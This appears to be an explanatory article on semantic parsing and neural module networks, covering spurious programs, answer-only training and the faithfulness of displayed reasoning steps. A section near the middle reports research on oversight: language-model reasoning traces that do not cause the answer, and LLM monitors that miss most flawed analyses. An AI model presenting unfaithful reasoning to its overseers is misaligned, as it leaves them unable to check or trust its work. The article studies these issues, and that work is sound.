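# Neural Module Networks and Semantic Parsing: Do Compositional Designs Reason the Way Their Structure Says?

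## What does it mean to answer a question by running a program?

Semantic parsing and neural module networks both answer a question automatically by turning it into a short program, which is a structured list of steps, and running that program on a database, a text or an image. Semantic parsing is the older method, with roots in the 1960s. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, traces its theory to the logician Richard Montague, who saw no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logic. Neural module networks date from 2015, when Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, replaced the fixed operations of earlier systems with small neural networks that learn from examples. Both methods flourished before large language models,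 and they were attractive both for their accuracy and because a person could read the steps.

### The dogs example

Take a photograph and the sentence "All the dogs are black". The question is whether the sentence is true of the photograph. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, write the sentence as this program:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

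The program runs from the inside out, like a formula in arithmetic. It finds the dogs and counts them, then finds the dogs again, keeps the black ones and counts those. If the two numbers are equal, all the dogs are black.

Now imagine a photograph of three dogs, two black and one brown, with a black cat and a red ball beside them. A standard object detector has drawn a box around each of the five things. If every step works, the run goes like this:

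| Step | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| `find[dogs]` | all five boxes | the two black dogs and the brown dog |
| `count` | those three boxes | 3 |
| `filter[black]` | the same three boxes | the two black dogs |
| `count` | those two boxes | 2 |
| `equal` | 3 and 2 | False |

The cat is black too, but `filter[black]` chooses only among the boxes it receives, so the cat never enters the count.

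The parser turns the sentence into the program, and the executor runs it. The result, here False, is the program's denotation. The denotation depends on the photograph, so the same program would return True if the brown dog were removed. Liang illustrates the difference between a program and its denotation with "What is the largest prime less than 10?", which becomes `max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10))`. One can understand that question without working out that the answer is 7. People who work on semantic parsing mostly call the program a "logical form", and people who work on module networks often call it a "layout".

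The two methods differ in the executor. A semantic parser would need someone to supply the photograph as a table, with a row for each object and columns for its kind and colour. A few lines of ordinary code could then carry out `find[dogs]` by selecting the rows whose kind is "dog". Most published work assumes a deterministic executor of this sort, according to *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018), so there is nothing in the executor to learn. A module network starts from the pixels, and nobody knows how to write by hand a rule that picks out dogs from pixels. It therefore uses a module, a small neural network meant to carry out one step. In the network that Subramanian and colleagues built for images, `find` and `filter` contain learned weights, while `equal` is a fixed formula.

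Modules pass their results to one another mostly as attention maps, which are sets of weights over the regions of an image. The 2015 network had a module `attend[dog]`, the forerunner of `find[dogs]`, whose output was a grid of numbers that should be large over dogs and small everywhere else. Subramanian and colleagues instead attach one probability to each box. On the imagined photograph, a good `find[dogs]` might give the three dogs 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, the cat 0.10 and the ball 0.05. The simplest `count` they tried adds these up, to 2.90. If `filter[black]` then lowers them to 0.90, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, the second count is 1.85. `equal` computes the probability that the two counts agree. For each whole number, it multiplies the probability that the first count is that number by the probability that the second count is, and then it adds up the products.

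The module also needs the word "dogs" as input. Neural networks operate on numbers, so each word enters as a vector, a list of numbers (768 in this network). Training adjusts these vectors until words with similar uses have similar vectors. In modern networks, a word's vector also depends on the words around it, so the vector for "dogs" in "All the dogs are black" may contain some information about "black". Another attention map, over the words of the sentence, determines which word vectors each module receives.

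These weights are usually learned from answers alone. A training example consists of the photograph, the sentence and the word "False". The training procedure runs the network, compares its answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more likely. Nobody labels where the dogs are or whether `filter[black]` kept the right one. This is called answer-only supervision, and it is appealing because, as Liang notes, answers are much easier to collect from crowdworkers than logical forms are. But on a true-or-false sentence, each example supplies only one bit for all the modules to learn from, and a random guess is right half the time. Andreas and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the modules' specialisation to individual tasks "arises naturally from the training objective".

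### What the design offers

A good reason to build systems this way is that a person can inspect more than the final answer. When a module network answers "False", it also outputs the boxes it counted, whereas an ordinary neural network gives no indication of why it produced that answer.

This helps most when the answer is wrong. Suppose the network outputs True for the imagined photograph. `find[dogs]` may have missed the brown dog because it was lying in shadow, so that both counts came to 2. Or `find[dogs]` may have marked all three dogs and `filter[black]` let the brown one through, so that both counts came to 3. These errors need different repairs, and the intermediate outputs show which one to make. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Iterated Decomposition*, with language models in place of modules. For one task, describing the placebo used in a clinical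 trial, their program first found the relevant section of the paper and then extracted the answer from it. When the description was wrong, they checked whether the program had found the wrong section or misread the right one, and repaired that step. Repeating this process raised accuracy on held-out papers to 65%, from 25% for a simpler baseline.

The other benefit is reuse. Andreas and colleagues point out that "Where is the dog?" shares one part with "What color is the dog?" and another with "Where is the cat?" A module that has learned to locate dogs from one question should therefore work in other questions about dogs, including those that combine modules in ways that never occurred in training. They also suggest that users could skip English and assemble the trained modules themselves, with queries like `IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog))`. There is some evidence that sharing helps. In *Explainable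 Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) trained one set of modules both to answer questions about computer-rendered scenes of simple objects and to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. When there were no human-written layouts to learn from, joint training raised accuracy modestly, from 93.0% to 93.9% on the questions and from 93.4% to 95.4% on the phrases.

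A person can use module names to diagnose errors or plan reuse only if the names accurately describe what the modules do. If `find` has learned to do something other than finding, there is no point in repairing it for missing a dog or reusing it for a new query.

### A wrong program and a wrong module

A system of this kind can mislead a reader of its steps in two ways, and both are compatible with a right answer.

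A program can give the right answer without expressing the question. Suppose the parser turns "All the dogs are black" into `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[white](find[dogs])))`. The imagined photograph has three dogs, none of them white, so the program returns False. The answer is right and every module has worked correctly, but the program tests whether all the dogs are white. Given a photograph of two white dogs, it would wrongly return True. Checking answers removes some wrong programs. For example, Liang's toy grammar contains a bad rule that turns "largest" into `min`, and the resulting program gives 2 as the largest prime below 10, which any answer key would show to be wrong. Researchers call wrong programs that still give the right answer spurious.

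The other is that a step does not do what its name describes. Here the parser gets the program right, but `find[dogs]` marks only the two black dogs, and `filter[black]` then keeps just one of them. Two does not equal one, so the answer is False, which is again correct. Subramanian and colleagues show a similar failure in a trained network, which correctly answers False to this same sentence even though its `find` misses one of the dogs.

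A semantic parser can produce a wrong program, but the program's steps are rarely carried out wrongly because fixed code runs them. Bugs in the code or false entries in the database can still cause errors, but these can be fixed in ordinary ways. A module network can go wrong at either stage, because it needs a parser as well as modules. Anyone studying the modules therefore has to supply a gold program, one known to express the question correctly. Otherwise, an error caused by a wrong step in the program may be attributed to the module that ran it.

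The two faults also call for different checks. A reader who knows the notation can spot a wrong program by comparing it with the sentence and seeing "white" where "black" should be. An error in a module doesn't show in the program, so the reader has to compare the module's output with the photograph.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

The usual terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its answer. For a system that runs programs, faithfulness means that the stated steps produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing the two properties. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.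 An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case, worse than one nobody believes.

Faithfulness is also different from accuracy. The researcher Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer. When `find[dogs]` misses the brown dog in the shadow and the network answers True, the answer is wrong, but the displayed steps may still be a faithful account of how the network reached it. The program with "white" in it is also faithful, because its steps produced the answer, but it doesn't answer the question that was asked. The case of the wrong module is plainly unfaithful, because `find[dogs]` did not find the dogs, even though the answer is right and the program reads well.

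On the imagined photograph, a `find[dogs]` module that has learned to find all dogs but misses one in the shadow gives exactly the same output as one that has learned to find only black dogs. Telling them apart takes many photographs, including some of brown dogs in good light, and even then they will probably show only that the module is right about some proportion of dogs. That fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. They also insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. They had attention in mind, but anyone who gives a module an English name makes the same sort of claim.

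Module networks do at least make the claim easy to test. `find[dogs]` returns a set of boxes, which anyone can compare with the dogs in the image. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a language model's decision process, by contrast, is not directly observable, so researchers have to judge the faithfulness of its explanations through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

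This matters for oversight, which means people checking what automatic systems do. When an answer is easy to check, seeing the steps is a convenience. But Reppert and colleagues are concerned with cases like long-range forecasting, where nobody can wait for the outcome and people must judge an answer mostly by the quality of its reasoning. Even when answers can be checked, checking them alone can miss bad reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared ways of training a model to grade solutions to mathematics problems. Feedback on each step produced a better grader than feedback on final answers, under which a solution gets full marks even if it reaches the right result by incorrect reasoning.

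Still, a person who checks the steps learns something about the answer only if those steps helped produce it. This is not a safe assumption for the written reasoning of language models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports experiments that cut the reasoning short at steps where the model's answer already appeared to be fixed. Cutting there preserved or improved the final answer more often than cutting at comparable steps elsewhere, which suggests that much of the text did not help produce the answer.

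The checker must also be able to recognize errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three language models some analyses of security flaws in computer code, along with the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. The jury marked as incorrect only 4 of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had judged incorrect. They argue that whether a monitor can use a trace is a separate question from whether the trace is faithful, and needs its own evidence. When the task is to find dogs in a photograph, the checker is rarely the problem, so most of the doubt is about the modules.

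## How did semantic parsers turn questions into executable logical forms?

Most of that doubt doesn't apply to semantic parsers because fixed code runs their programs, so the main question is where the programs come from. At first, people wrote the rules that produced them. From the 1990s, systems learned those rules from questions that experts had paired with programs, and from about 2010 some learned from questions paired only with answers.

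### Rules written by hand

LUNAR answered English questions about the chemistry of the rocks that Apollo 11 brought back from the moon. William Woods and colleagues built it at the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, with support from NASA. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, describes its output as a "disposable program" for answering one question. A request for the samples that contain silicon became:

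`(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) : (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))`

The executor checks the samples for silicon one at a time and prints the names of those that contain it. `CONTAIN` and the other operators are ordinary subroutines in the programming language Lisp. Woods took the meaning of an expression to be the procedure it runs, an idea he called procedural semantics.

To turn English into such a line, LUNAR first built a syntax tree using an English grammar, then applied rules that matched patterns in the tree and produced pieces of program. A geologist could ask about aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the database listed them as `AL203` and `TYPEAS`. Making this possible took a lot of work, including compiling a dictionary of about 3,500 words.

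Woods (2010) recalls in *The Right Tools* that LUNAR took live questions from lunar scientists at a conference in January 1971, six months after the project began. It answered 78% of them correctly, failed on 12% because of clerical slips such as dictionary errors, and failed on 10% because of serious problems in parsing or interpretation. These figures exclude comparatives, which the system could not yet handle, and questions about anything outside the database. This was still a good result for 1971, but Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011) note in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* that systems of this kind became difficult to extend to new subjects and more complex sentences.

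### Learning from annotated programs

The alternative was to collect examples and have a computer learn the rules from them. GeoQuery became the standard collection. It has a database of about 800 facts about United States geography and a set of English questions, each paired with a query in the logic programming language Prolog. According to *A Database Query Application*, researchers chose the subject because they could compare their results with Geobase, an existing hand-built system that answered questions about the same facts. Undergraduates wrote the first 250 questions, and the full set on UT Austin's *Welcome to Geoquery!* page has 880 pairs.

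In *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, Zelle and Mooney (1996) trained a system called CHILL on questions paired with database queries, and it outperformed a hand-built system. CHILL started with a very permissive parser and learned rules that controlled what the parser did at each point in the sentence. People still had to supply a dictionary of word meanings.

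Zettlemoyer and Collins (2005), in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, had the computer learn most of the dictionary as well. The training data pairs "Utah borders Idaho" with the program `borders(utah, idaho)`, but doesn't link the verb to the predicate `borders` (a predicate is a named property or relation in the database). Their procedure therefore pairs every string of words in the sentence with every piece of meaning that its rules can extract from the program, which produces some absurd entries, including one in which "borders" means Idaho. It then finds the most probable way of building the program given for the sentence and keeps only the entries used there. On GeoQuery, this cut the candidate entries per question from an average of 394 to about five. Most of the surviving entries were sensible, such as one that defined "the largest" as the item with the greatest area.

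When the resulting parser produced a program for a test question, the program was entirely correct 96% of the time, but it produced none for many questions. During development, it could not parse "Through which states does the Mississippi run" because no entry in its lexicon allowed "run" to connect with a "through" at the front of the sentence.

### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks "What is the largest state that borders Texas?" and the database contains just six states:

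| State | Neighbours in the table | Land area (thousand square miles) | Population in 2020 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Arkansas, Louisiana, New Mexico, Oklahoma | 261 | 29.1 |
| New Mexico | Colorado, Oklahoma, Texas | 121 | 2.1 |
| Colorado | New Mexico, Oklahoma | 104 | 5.8 |
| Oklahoma | Arkansas, Colorado, New Mexico, Texas | 69 | 4.0 |
| Arkansas | Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas | 52 | 3.0 |
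| Louisiana | Arkansas, Texas | 43 | 4.7 |

In a grammar like that of Zettlemoyer and Collins, a dictionary entry gives both a meaning and the kinds of phrase that the word can combine with. "Texas" is a name and means `texas`. "Borders" means the relation `borders` and combines with a name on its right, so "borders Texas" becomes `λx.borders(x, texas)`. The symbol `λx` can be read as "the set of all x such that". "State" means `λx.state(x)`, the set of all states. "That" joins the noun on its left to the description on its right, which gives `λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas)`, where `∧` means "and". Finally, "the largest" combines with the whole phrase to its right and selects the member with the greatest area:

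`argmax(λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas), λx.size(x))`

The executor runs this on the table. Four states border Texas, their areas are 121, 69, 52 and 43, and the program returns New Mexico.

This derivation assumes a clean dictionary, which a system doesn't have while it is still learning. Say it has yet to settle whether "largest" calls for the maximum (`argmax`) or the minimum (`argmin`), and whether the quantity is area or population. The grammar then builds four programs for the same question, and the parser must choose among them. It does so with a log-linear model, which gives each program z for a question x the probability

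`p(z | x) = exp(φ(x, z) · θ) / Σ exp(φ(x, z′) · θ)`

Here `φ(x, z)` is a list of features, each counting how often some pattern occurs in the question and program together, and `θ` holds one weight per feature. The dot product multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results to give a score. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated scores over all candidates z′ gives probabilities p(z | x) that add up to 1.

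The example needs only four features, which record whether "largest" occurs with `argmax`, `argmin`, `size` or `population`. Their weights are 0.5, −0.5, 0.23 and −0.23, respectively.

| What the program selects among states bordering Texas | Score | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest area | 0.73 | 0.45 | New Mexico |
| greatest population | 0.27 | 0.28 | Louisiana |
| smallest area | −0.27 | 0.16 | Louisiana |
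| smallest population | −0.73 | 0.10 | New Mexico |

The program for greatest area gets the highest score. Real systems use the same arithmetic with many more features. Liang and colleagues list 17 features for the phrase "states that border Texas". The feature that pairs the word "states" with the predicate `state` has the largest weight, 3.26.

### Learning from answers

With annotated programs, training adjusts the weights to make the annotated program more probable. But writing those programs requires knowing a formal language, which makes large collections expensive, as Liang and colleagues point out. In 2010, Clarke and colleagues showed that a parser could learn from much less. *Toward Code Generation* (Lee, Gottschlich and Roth, 2021) describes their method as needing only a yes-or-no signal about each response.

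Liang and colleagues trained on question-answer pairs, treating the program as an unknown to infer. For training questions x₁, x₂ and so on, with answers y₁, y₂ and so on, the weights should maximise

`O(θ) = Σᵢ log Σ p(z | xᵢ), where the inner sum covers every z with ⟦z⟧ = yᵢ`

`⟦z⟧` is the denotation of z, the result of running it. The inner sum therefore adds up the probabilities of all the programs that return the right answer, whatever they mean. In practice the objective also includes a penalty on large weights.

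When every weight is still zero, each of the four programs for the Texas question has probability 0.25. New Mexico is both the largest of the four neighbours and the least populous, so two programs return the right answer, and training is meant to shift probability towards them. One uses `argmax` and `size`, and the other uses `argmin` and `population`. The two wrong programs pair `argmax` with `population` and `argmin` with `size`. Each of these four elements therefore appears in one right program and one wrong one, so the adjustments cancel and training on this question alone changes no weights.

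Training then moves to a second question, "What is the largest state?" The answer is Texas, which ranks first in the table in both area and population. Both `argmax` programs return Texas and both `argmin` programs return something else, so an update with a step size of 1 raises the weight for `argmax` to 0.5 and lowers the weight for `argmin` to −0.5. When training returns to the Texas question, the greatest-area program has probability 0.37 and the smallest-population program has 0.13. Both still return New Mexico, but the update credits programs that return the right answer in proportion to their current probabilities, so the greatest-area program gets most of the credit. The weight for `size` rises to 0.23 and the weight for `population` falls to −0.23, which gives the weights in the table above. The parser needed both questions to learn what "largest" means, because each one alone left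 two programs that returned the right answer.

Semantic parsers can learn from answers instead of programs mainly because words recur across questions, so a wrong reading that happens to give the right answer to one question will often fail on another. But if a wrong reading had given the right answers to most of the training questions, the same training process would have strengthened that reading instead.

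### Why the sum is only approximate

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with a question's length, so listing them all was infeasible for realistic questions. Liang and colleagues also deliberately used a loose dictionary. In its basic version, any common noun could stand for `city`, `state` or `river`, and the model's weights determined which one was chosen.

A parser can total the scores of a large number of programs without writing them out one by one, as long as each program's score is the sum of the scores of its parts. It computes a total for each stretch of the question once and reuses it in every longer stretch, a method called dynamic programming. But the training objective requires the total for only the programs that return the right answer, and no single part of a program determines whether the whole program will return it. The fragment `λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x,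 texas)` occurs in all four candidates above, but only two of them return New Mexico.

Parsers therefore use beam search. They build programs for short spans of the question first, then for longer ones until they cover the whole question, and keep only the K highest-scoring fragments at each stage. Liang and colleagues set K to 100. The sum then includes only the programs that remain. With a K of 2 at the last stage of the Texas example, only the two `argmax` programs would remain, and the probability of New Mexico would be 0.61 instead of 0.55. That does little harm here, but if the weights had favoured `argmin`, the parser would have dropped the correct program, and training on that question could not have recovered it.

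Good weights and good candidate programs therefore depend on each other. Liang and colleagues alternate between searching for programs with the current weights and improving the weights on the programs found, for five rounds by default. This isn't guaranteed to converge, though they report that it did in practice. Even with a fixed set of candidates, the weights may reach only a local optimum. Each round of training leaves out questions for which no surviving program gives the right answer. Clarke and colleagues are stricter and learn from a question only if the highest-scoring program answers it correctly. Their parser has to be fairly good before it can start learning, so they give it more prior knowledge, including syntactic analyses of the questions.

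The term "answer-only" is also not entirely accurate, because both teams supplied links between words and predicates by hand. Liang remarks that the rules people build into a practical parser often matter as much as the training examples.

### From 800 facts to Wikipedia tables

Once training examples needed only a question and an answer, researchers could collect far more of them and try much broader subjects. In 2013 Berant and colleagues released WebQuestions, a set of 5,810 questions that people had asked on the web, such as "what do australia call their money?" The answers come from Freebase, a large collaborative database of general knowledge. Liang describes these questions as more varied and realistic than earlier ones but not very compositional, meaning that few require combining several operations.

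Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, wanted to combine broad subject matter with complicated questions. For WikiTableQuestions, they took 2,108 tables from Wikipedia and paid crowdworkers to write questions about them, with prompts that encouraged calculation and comparison. Other workers answered the questions, and they kept an answer only if at least two workers agreed on it, which left 22,033 questions.

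The test tables never appear in training, so a parser constantly encounters column headings that cannot be in its dictionary. Pasupat and Liang let the parser use any column of the table in a program, even if no word in the question matched it, and relied on the model's weights to give bad programs low scores. One of their questions, about a table of host cities, is "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" A correct program selects the rows for Greece, takes the last one and returns its year, 2004. A bad candidate takes the last row of the entire table and returns 2012. One feature lowers this program's score because it leaves out Greece, which the question mentions.

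| Data | Training signal | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | annotated programs | Zettlemoyer and Collins | 79.3% |
| GeoQuery | annotated programs | Clarke and colleagues | 80.4% |
| GeoQuery | answers | Clarke and colleagues | 73.2% |
| GeoQuery | answers | Liang and colleagues | 84.0% |
| GeoQuery | answers, plus one hand-picked word per predicate | Liang and colleagues | 87.6% |
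| WebQuestions | answers | best system by 2016 | 52.5% |
| WikiTableQuestions | answers | Pasupat and Liang | 37.1% |

The GeoQuery rows are only roughly comparable. Zettlemoyer and Collins trained on 600 questions and scored their parser on whether its programs were correct, while the four rows below theirs use a smaller split with 250 training questions. Within that split, the parser from Liang and colleagues, trained on answers, did better than the earlier parser trained on programs. According to Liang, the best GeoQuery results by 2016 were around 90% with either kind of training. On this small, tidy database, then, training on answers did not reduce accuracy, even though they are cheaper to collect than programs.

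The score on Wikipedia tables is low by comparison, but well above the 24.3% of a simpler parser that could only look things up and count. Pasupat and Liang attribute only a quarter of the errors to ranking, meaning that the parser chose the wrong program. Most of the rest involved question types outside the grammar, names that did not match the table's wording, or cells such as "Beijing, China" that combine two facts.

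### What the fixed executor guarantees

With this design, the answer follows from the program if the code and data are sound. Anyone who repeats the steps of the greatest-area program on the six-state table must get New Mexico. *TAPAS* (2020), a later system trained on the answers in WikiTableQuestions, lacks this guarantee because it predicts a selection of cells or a number directly, without a program the reader can rerun.

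Even among semantic parsers, the guarantee holds only if one program produces the answer. Pasupat and Liang run the most probable program and report its result. Liang and colleagues instead sum the probabilities of all surviving programs that return the same answer, and choose the answer with the highest total. In the Texas example, New Mexico would win with 0.55, including 0.10 from the program for smallest population. Showing only the top program would leave out part of the reason for the answer.

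The program may not follow from the question, because the parser chooses it using a dictionary, a set of weights and a beam, any of which can be wrong. Training on annotated programs penalises a program that differs from the annotation, but training on answers rewards any program that returns the right answer, including spurious ones.

Liang and colleagues had this problem with a second collection, of questions about job postings. Nearly half of the annotated programs returned no jobs, so an unrelated program that also returned nothing would have counted as correct. They replaced the database with 100 invented jobs and attached each possible employer, programming language and other attribute to each job at random, with probability 0.8, which gave some jobs several employers. A program for jobs at IBM and a program for jobs using Java would then return the same list with probability 0.68 to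 the power of 100, or about 2 in 100 million billion, so a program that returned the right answer was almost certainly correct.

Pasupat and Liang observe that on real tables, when the answer is a small number such as 2, a spurious program can reach it by counting rows with some irrelevant property. The parser found at least one program with the right answer for 76.7% of their development questions. When they allowed operations only where the question contained a suitable trigger, such as "how many" for counting, that share fell to 59.4%, while the parser's accuracy stayed at about 37%. They attribute the fall to the loss of spurious programs.

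## Can a parser reach the right answer with the wrong program?

Small numbers are especially easy to reach by accident. Take this invented table of five bridges:

| Bridge | Opened | Material | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey | 1874 | stone | 1 |
| Castle | 1931 | steel | 4 |
| Harbour | 1962 | steel | 6 |
| Mill | 1820 | stone | 2 |
| Station | 1998 | concrete | 4 |

The question is "How many of the bridges are stone?" and the answer is 2. At least five short programs return it:

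| Program | Why it returns 2 |
|---|---|
| `count(material = stone)` | Abbey and Mill are stone |
| `count(material = steel)` | Castle and Harbour are steel |
| `count(lanes = 4)` | Castle and Station have four lanes |
| `lanes(last(material = stone))` | Mill, the last stone bridge listed, has two lanes |
| `lanes(oldest)` | Mill, the oldest bridge, has two lanes |

Only `count(material = stone)` expresses the question. The other four are spurious, including one that mentions stone. Real tables allow far more spurious programs. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) built programs from a very general set of rules. On average, about 25,000 programs per WikiTableQuestions question returned the right answer. Some of these are different ways of writing the correct program, but most are spurious.

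### How an early lead grows

Training on answers rewards all five programs in proportion to the probabilities they already have. Suppose the random starting weights give `count(lanes = 4)` a probability of 0.18 and `count(material = stone)` only 0.02, and the beam has dropped the other three. The total is 0.20, so the four-lane program gets 90% of the credit and the correct program gets 10%.

If each program has its own weight, an update with a step size of 1 changes that weight by the program's share of the credit minus its current probability. The weight of the spurious four-lane program rises by 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72, and that of the correct program rises by 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. The spurious program was nine times as probable as the correct one before the update and is 17 times as probable after it.

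Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, call this the rich getting richer, and note that short programs start with an advantage. If an untrained parser chooses evenly among ten options at each step, a three-step program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen, and a five-step program 1 in 100,000. A spurious three-step program would then get 99% of the credit, and a correct five-step program 1%. Other questions about stone can reverse this advantage, but only if the correct program stays in the beam.

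Guu and colleagues changed training in two ways. When filling each place in the beam, their parser sometimes picks a partial program at random instead of the most probable one, which gives improbable programs a chance of being found. They also spread the credit more evenly, by raising each program's share q to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescaling the shares to add up to 1. The bridge programs' shares stay at 90% and 10% when β is 1, become 75% and 25% when β is 0.5, and become equal when β is 0.

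They tested this on SCONE, a collection of instructions for changing a small scene, such as moving a man in a yellow hat to the left of a woman in blue. The training data gives the scene before and after but no programs, and on average at least 1,600 programs per example produced the right final scene. For sequences of five instructions about people in coloured shirts and hats, random choices in the search raised accuracy from 20.1% to 33.5%. Without the random choices, a beam four times as wide reached only 13.9%. Giving equal credit to all successful programs raised accuracy further, to 42.4%. On another part of SCONE, however, equal credit lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 23.5%, and no single value of β was best everywhere.

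In one training example, the instruction describes two men by their shirts and hats, but the parser trained with the ordinary method gave a probability of 0.887 to a program that moves the second person to position 2. The modified parser gave no program more than 0.122 on the same instruction, and its most probable programs included correct ones. On test examples, the ordinary parser referred to people only by position.

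Equal credit keeps an early lead from deciding the outcome, but the parser needs more information to identify the correct program. With all five bridge programs in the beam, 80% of the credit would still go to spurious ones.

### Running the candidates on altered tables

Pasupat and Liang got that information by changing the table. They redraw the entries in each column at random from the original column, keeping sorted columns sorted. The bridge table might become:

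| Bridge | Opened | Material | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey | 1962 | stone | 4 |
| Castle | 1820 | stone | 1 |
| Harbour | 1998 | steel | 4 |
| Mill | 1931 | stone | 2 |
| Station | 1874 | concrete | 4 |

There are now three stone bridges. Counting the steel bridges returns 1, looking up the lanes of the oldest bridge returns 1, and looking up the lanes of the last stone bridge still returns 2, so a person's answer of 3 rules out all three programs. Counting the four-lane bridges also returns 3, so ruling out that program requires another table, such as one with a single stone bridge and two four-lane bridges.

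Somebody has to answer the question on each new table, so it matters which tables they see. Pasupat and Liang generated 30 per question and treated programs that agreed on all 30 as one candidate. They then chose the five tables whose answers would leave the least uncertainty about which candidate is correct. For N equally likely candidates, this uncertainty is

`(1/N) Σ |F| log₂ |F|`

where each F is a group of candidates that give the same answers on the chosen tables, and |F| is its size. The altered bridge table splits the five programs into groups of two, two and one, which reduces the uncertainty from 2.3 bits to 0.8.

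With perfect answers on the five tables, the method removed 98.3% of spurious programs. With answers from crowdworkers, it removed every program for 11.3% of the 177 questions tested, and removed the correct programs for 9%, because of mistakes, odd data or a different reading of the question. On the other questions it removed 92.1% of the spurious programs. When a question starts with 25,000 programs, more than a thousand can still remain. Pasupat and Liang did not train a parser on the remaining programs. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, mention a later parser that gained 7% in accuracy from using altered tables in training.

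### Four images and the 1-in-16 calculation

Spurious programs are a bigger problem when the only possible answers are True and False, as in NLVR, a dataset that Suhr and colleagues released in 2017. People wrote sentences such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall" about computer-drawn images, each with three boxes of coloured shapes. Parsers can work from a list of the shapes and their properties, so they don't need to recognise them in the image.

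In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) pair each sentence with four images and reward a program only if it is right on all four. A wrong program that is right half the time by chance then passes with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, if its results on the four images are independent. Many spurious programs still pass because a parser tries many candidates. Among 40 such wrong programs, the beam size Goldman and colleagues used, 2.5 would pass on average, and there is a 92% chance that at least one would.

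The independence assumption fails for many of the programs that a parser finds. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) shows the candidate programs that passed for the sentence "There are 2 black blocks". One checks only whether the boxes contain any object. Every image contains objects, so this program always returns True and could have passed only because all four images were labeled True. With those labels, a program that always returns True is certain to pass all four images if it passes one.

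It also fails for programs that are nearly correct. "At least 2" and "exactly 2" give different results only on images with three or more of the objects being counted, so if none of the four images has that many, both programs pass or both fail. Lee and colleagues labelled the surviving programs for 30 training sentences by hand and ran them on images from other sentences. On average, the spurious programs agreed with the majority of candidates on about 90% of those images, and the majority was nearly always right. A program that agrees with the correct one on 90% of images has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of passing four independent tests. The 90% comes from programs that had already passed, so spurious programs in general probably agree less often, but training rewards the ones that pass.

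More pictures help rule out wrong programs only if they show something different. NLVR has 24 pictures per sentence, but they come from four lists of objects, with six pictures for each list. A program that runs on the lists gives the same result for all six pictures of a list.

Goldman and colleagues found that the four-image rule was necessary but not sufficient. When they rewarded programs for each image separately, their parser's accuracy fell to 58.2%, barely better than always answering True. When they kept the rule but trained from scratch with the method of Guu and colleagues, accuracy was only 53.2%.

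### Evidence from other sentences

Goldman and colleagues made up the difference with what they call abstract examples. "There are exactly 3 yellow squares touching the wall" and "There are at least 2 blue circles touching the wall" become the same pattern when category labels replace the quantities, colours and shapes. About 200 patterns cover half of the 3,163 training sentences. Goldman and colleagues wrote programs for 106 patterns by hand, then filled in different words to generate 6,158 sentences with programs. They trained the parser on these before it learned from answers alone. During answer-only training, the parser also recorded which abstract programs had succeeded for each pattern and tried them again on new sentences. A program that is right about yellow squares by luck is unlikely to be right about blue circles too. The method worked well, but the 106 hand-written programs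 gave the parser supervision beyond answers.

*Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) compares sentences that share a phrase. "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" should have programs that share a part. The parser's attention weights indicate which steps of each program came from the shared phrase, and training gives extra reward when those steps match.

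This only works if the programming language expresses the phrase the same way in both sentences. The existing language for NLVR didn't, because it had special functions for boxes that duplicated the functions for objects. Gupta and colleagues replaced these with one general function for selecting boxes, and this change alone produced most of their improvement. A parser that misreads a phrase the same way every time can still earn the reward, because it is consistent.

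Lee and colleagues compare the candidates for a single sentence by running them all on 80 images taken from similar sentences. They record the most common result for each image, and discard any program that agrees with it on fewer than 80% of the images. The results on NLVR's development set show how far these methods have come:

| Method | Accuracy | Sentences right on all four images |
|---|---|---|
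| Always answering True | 55.3% | – |
| Guu and colleagues, rerun on NLVR | 53.2% | 7.1% |
| Goldman and colleagues, each image rewarded separately | 58.2% | 11.2% |
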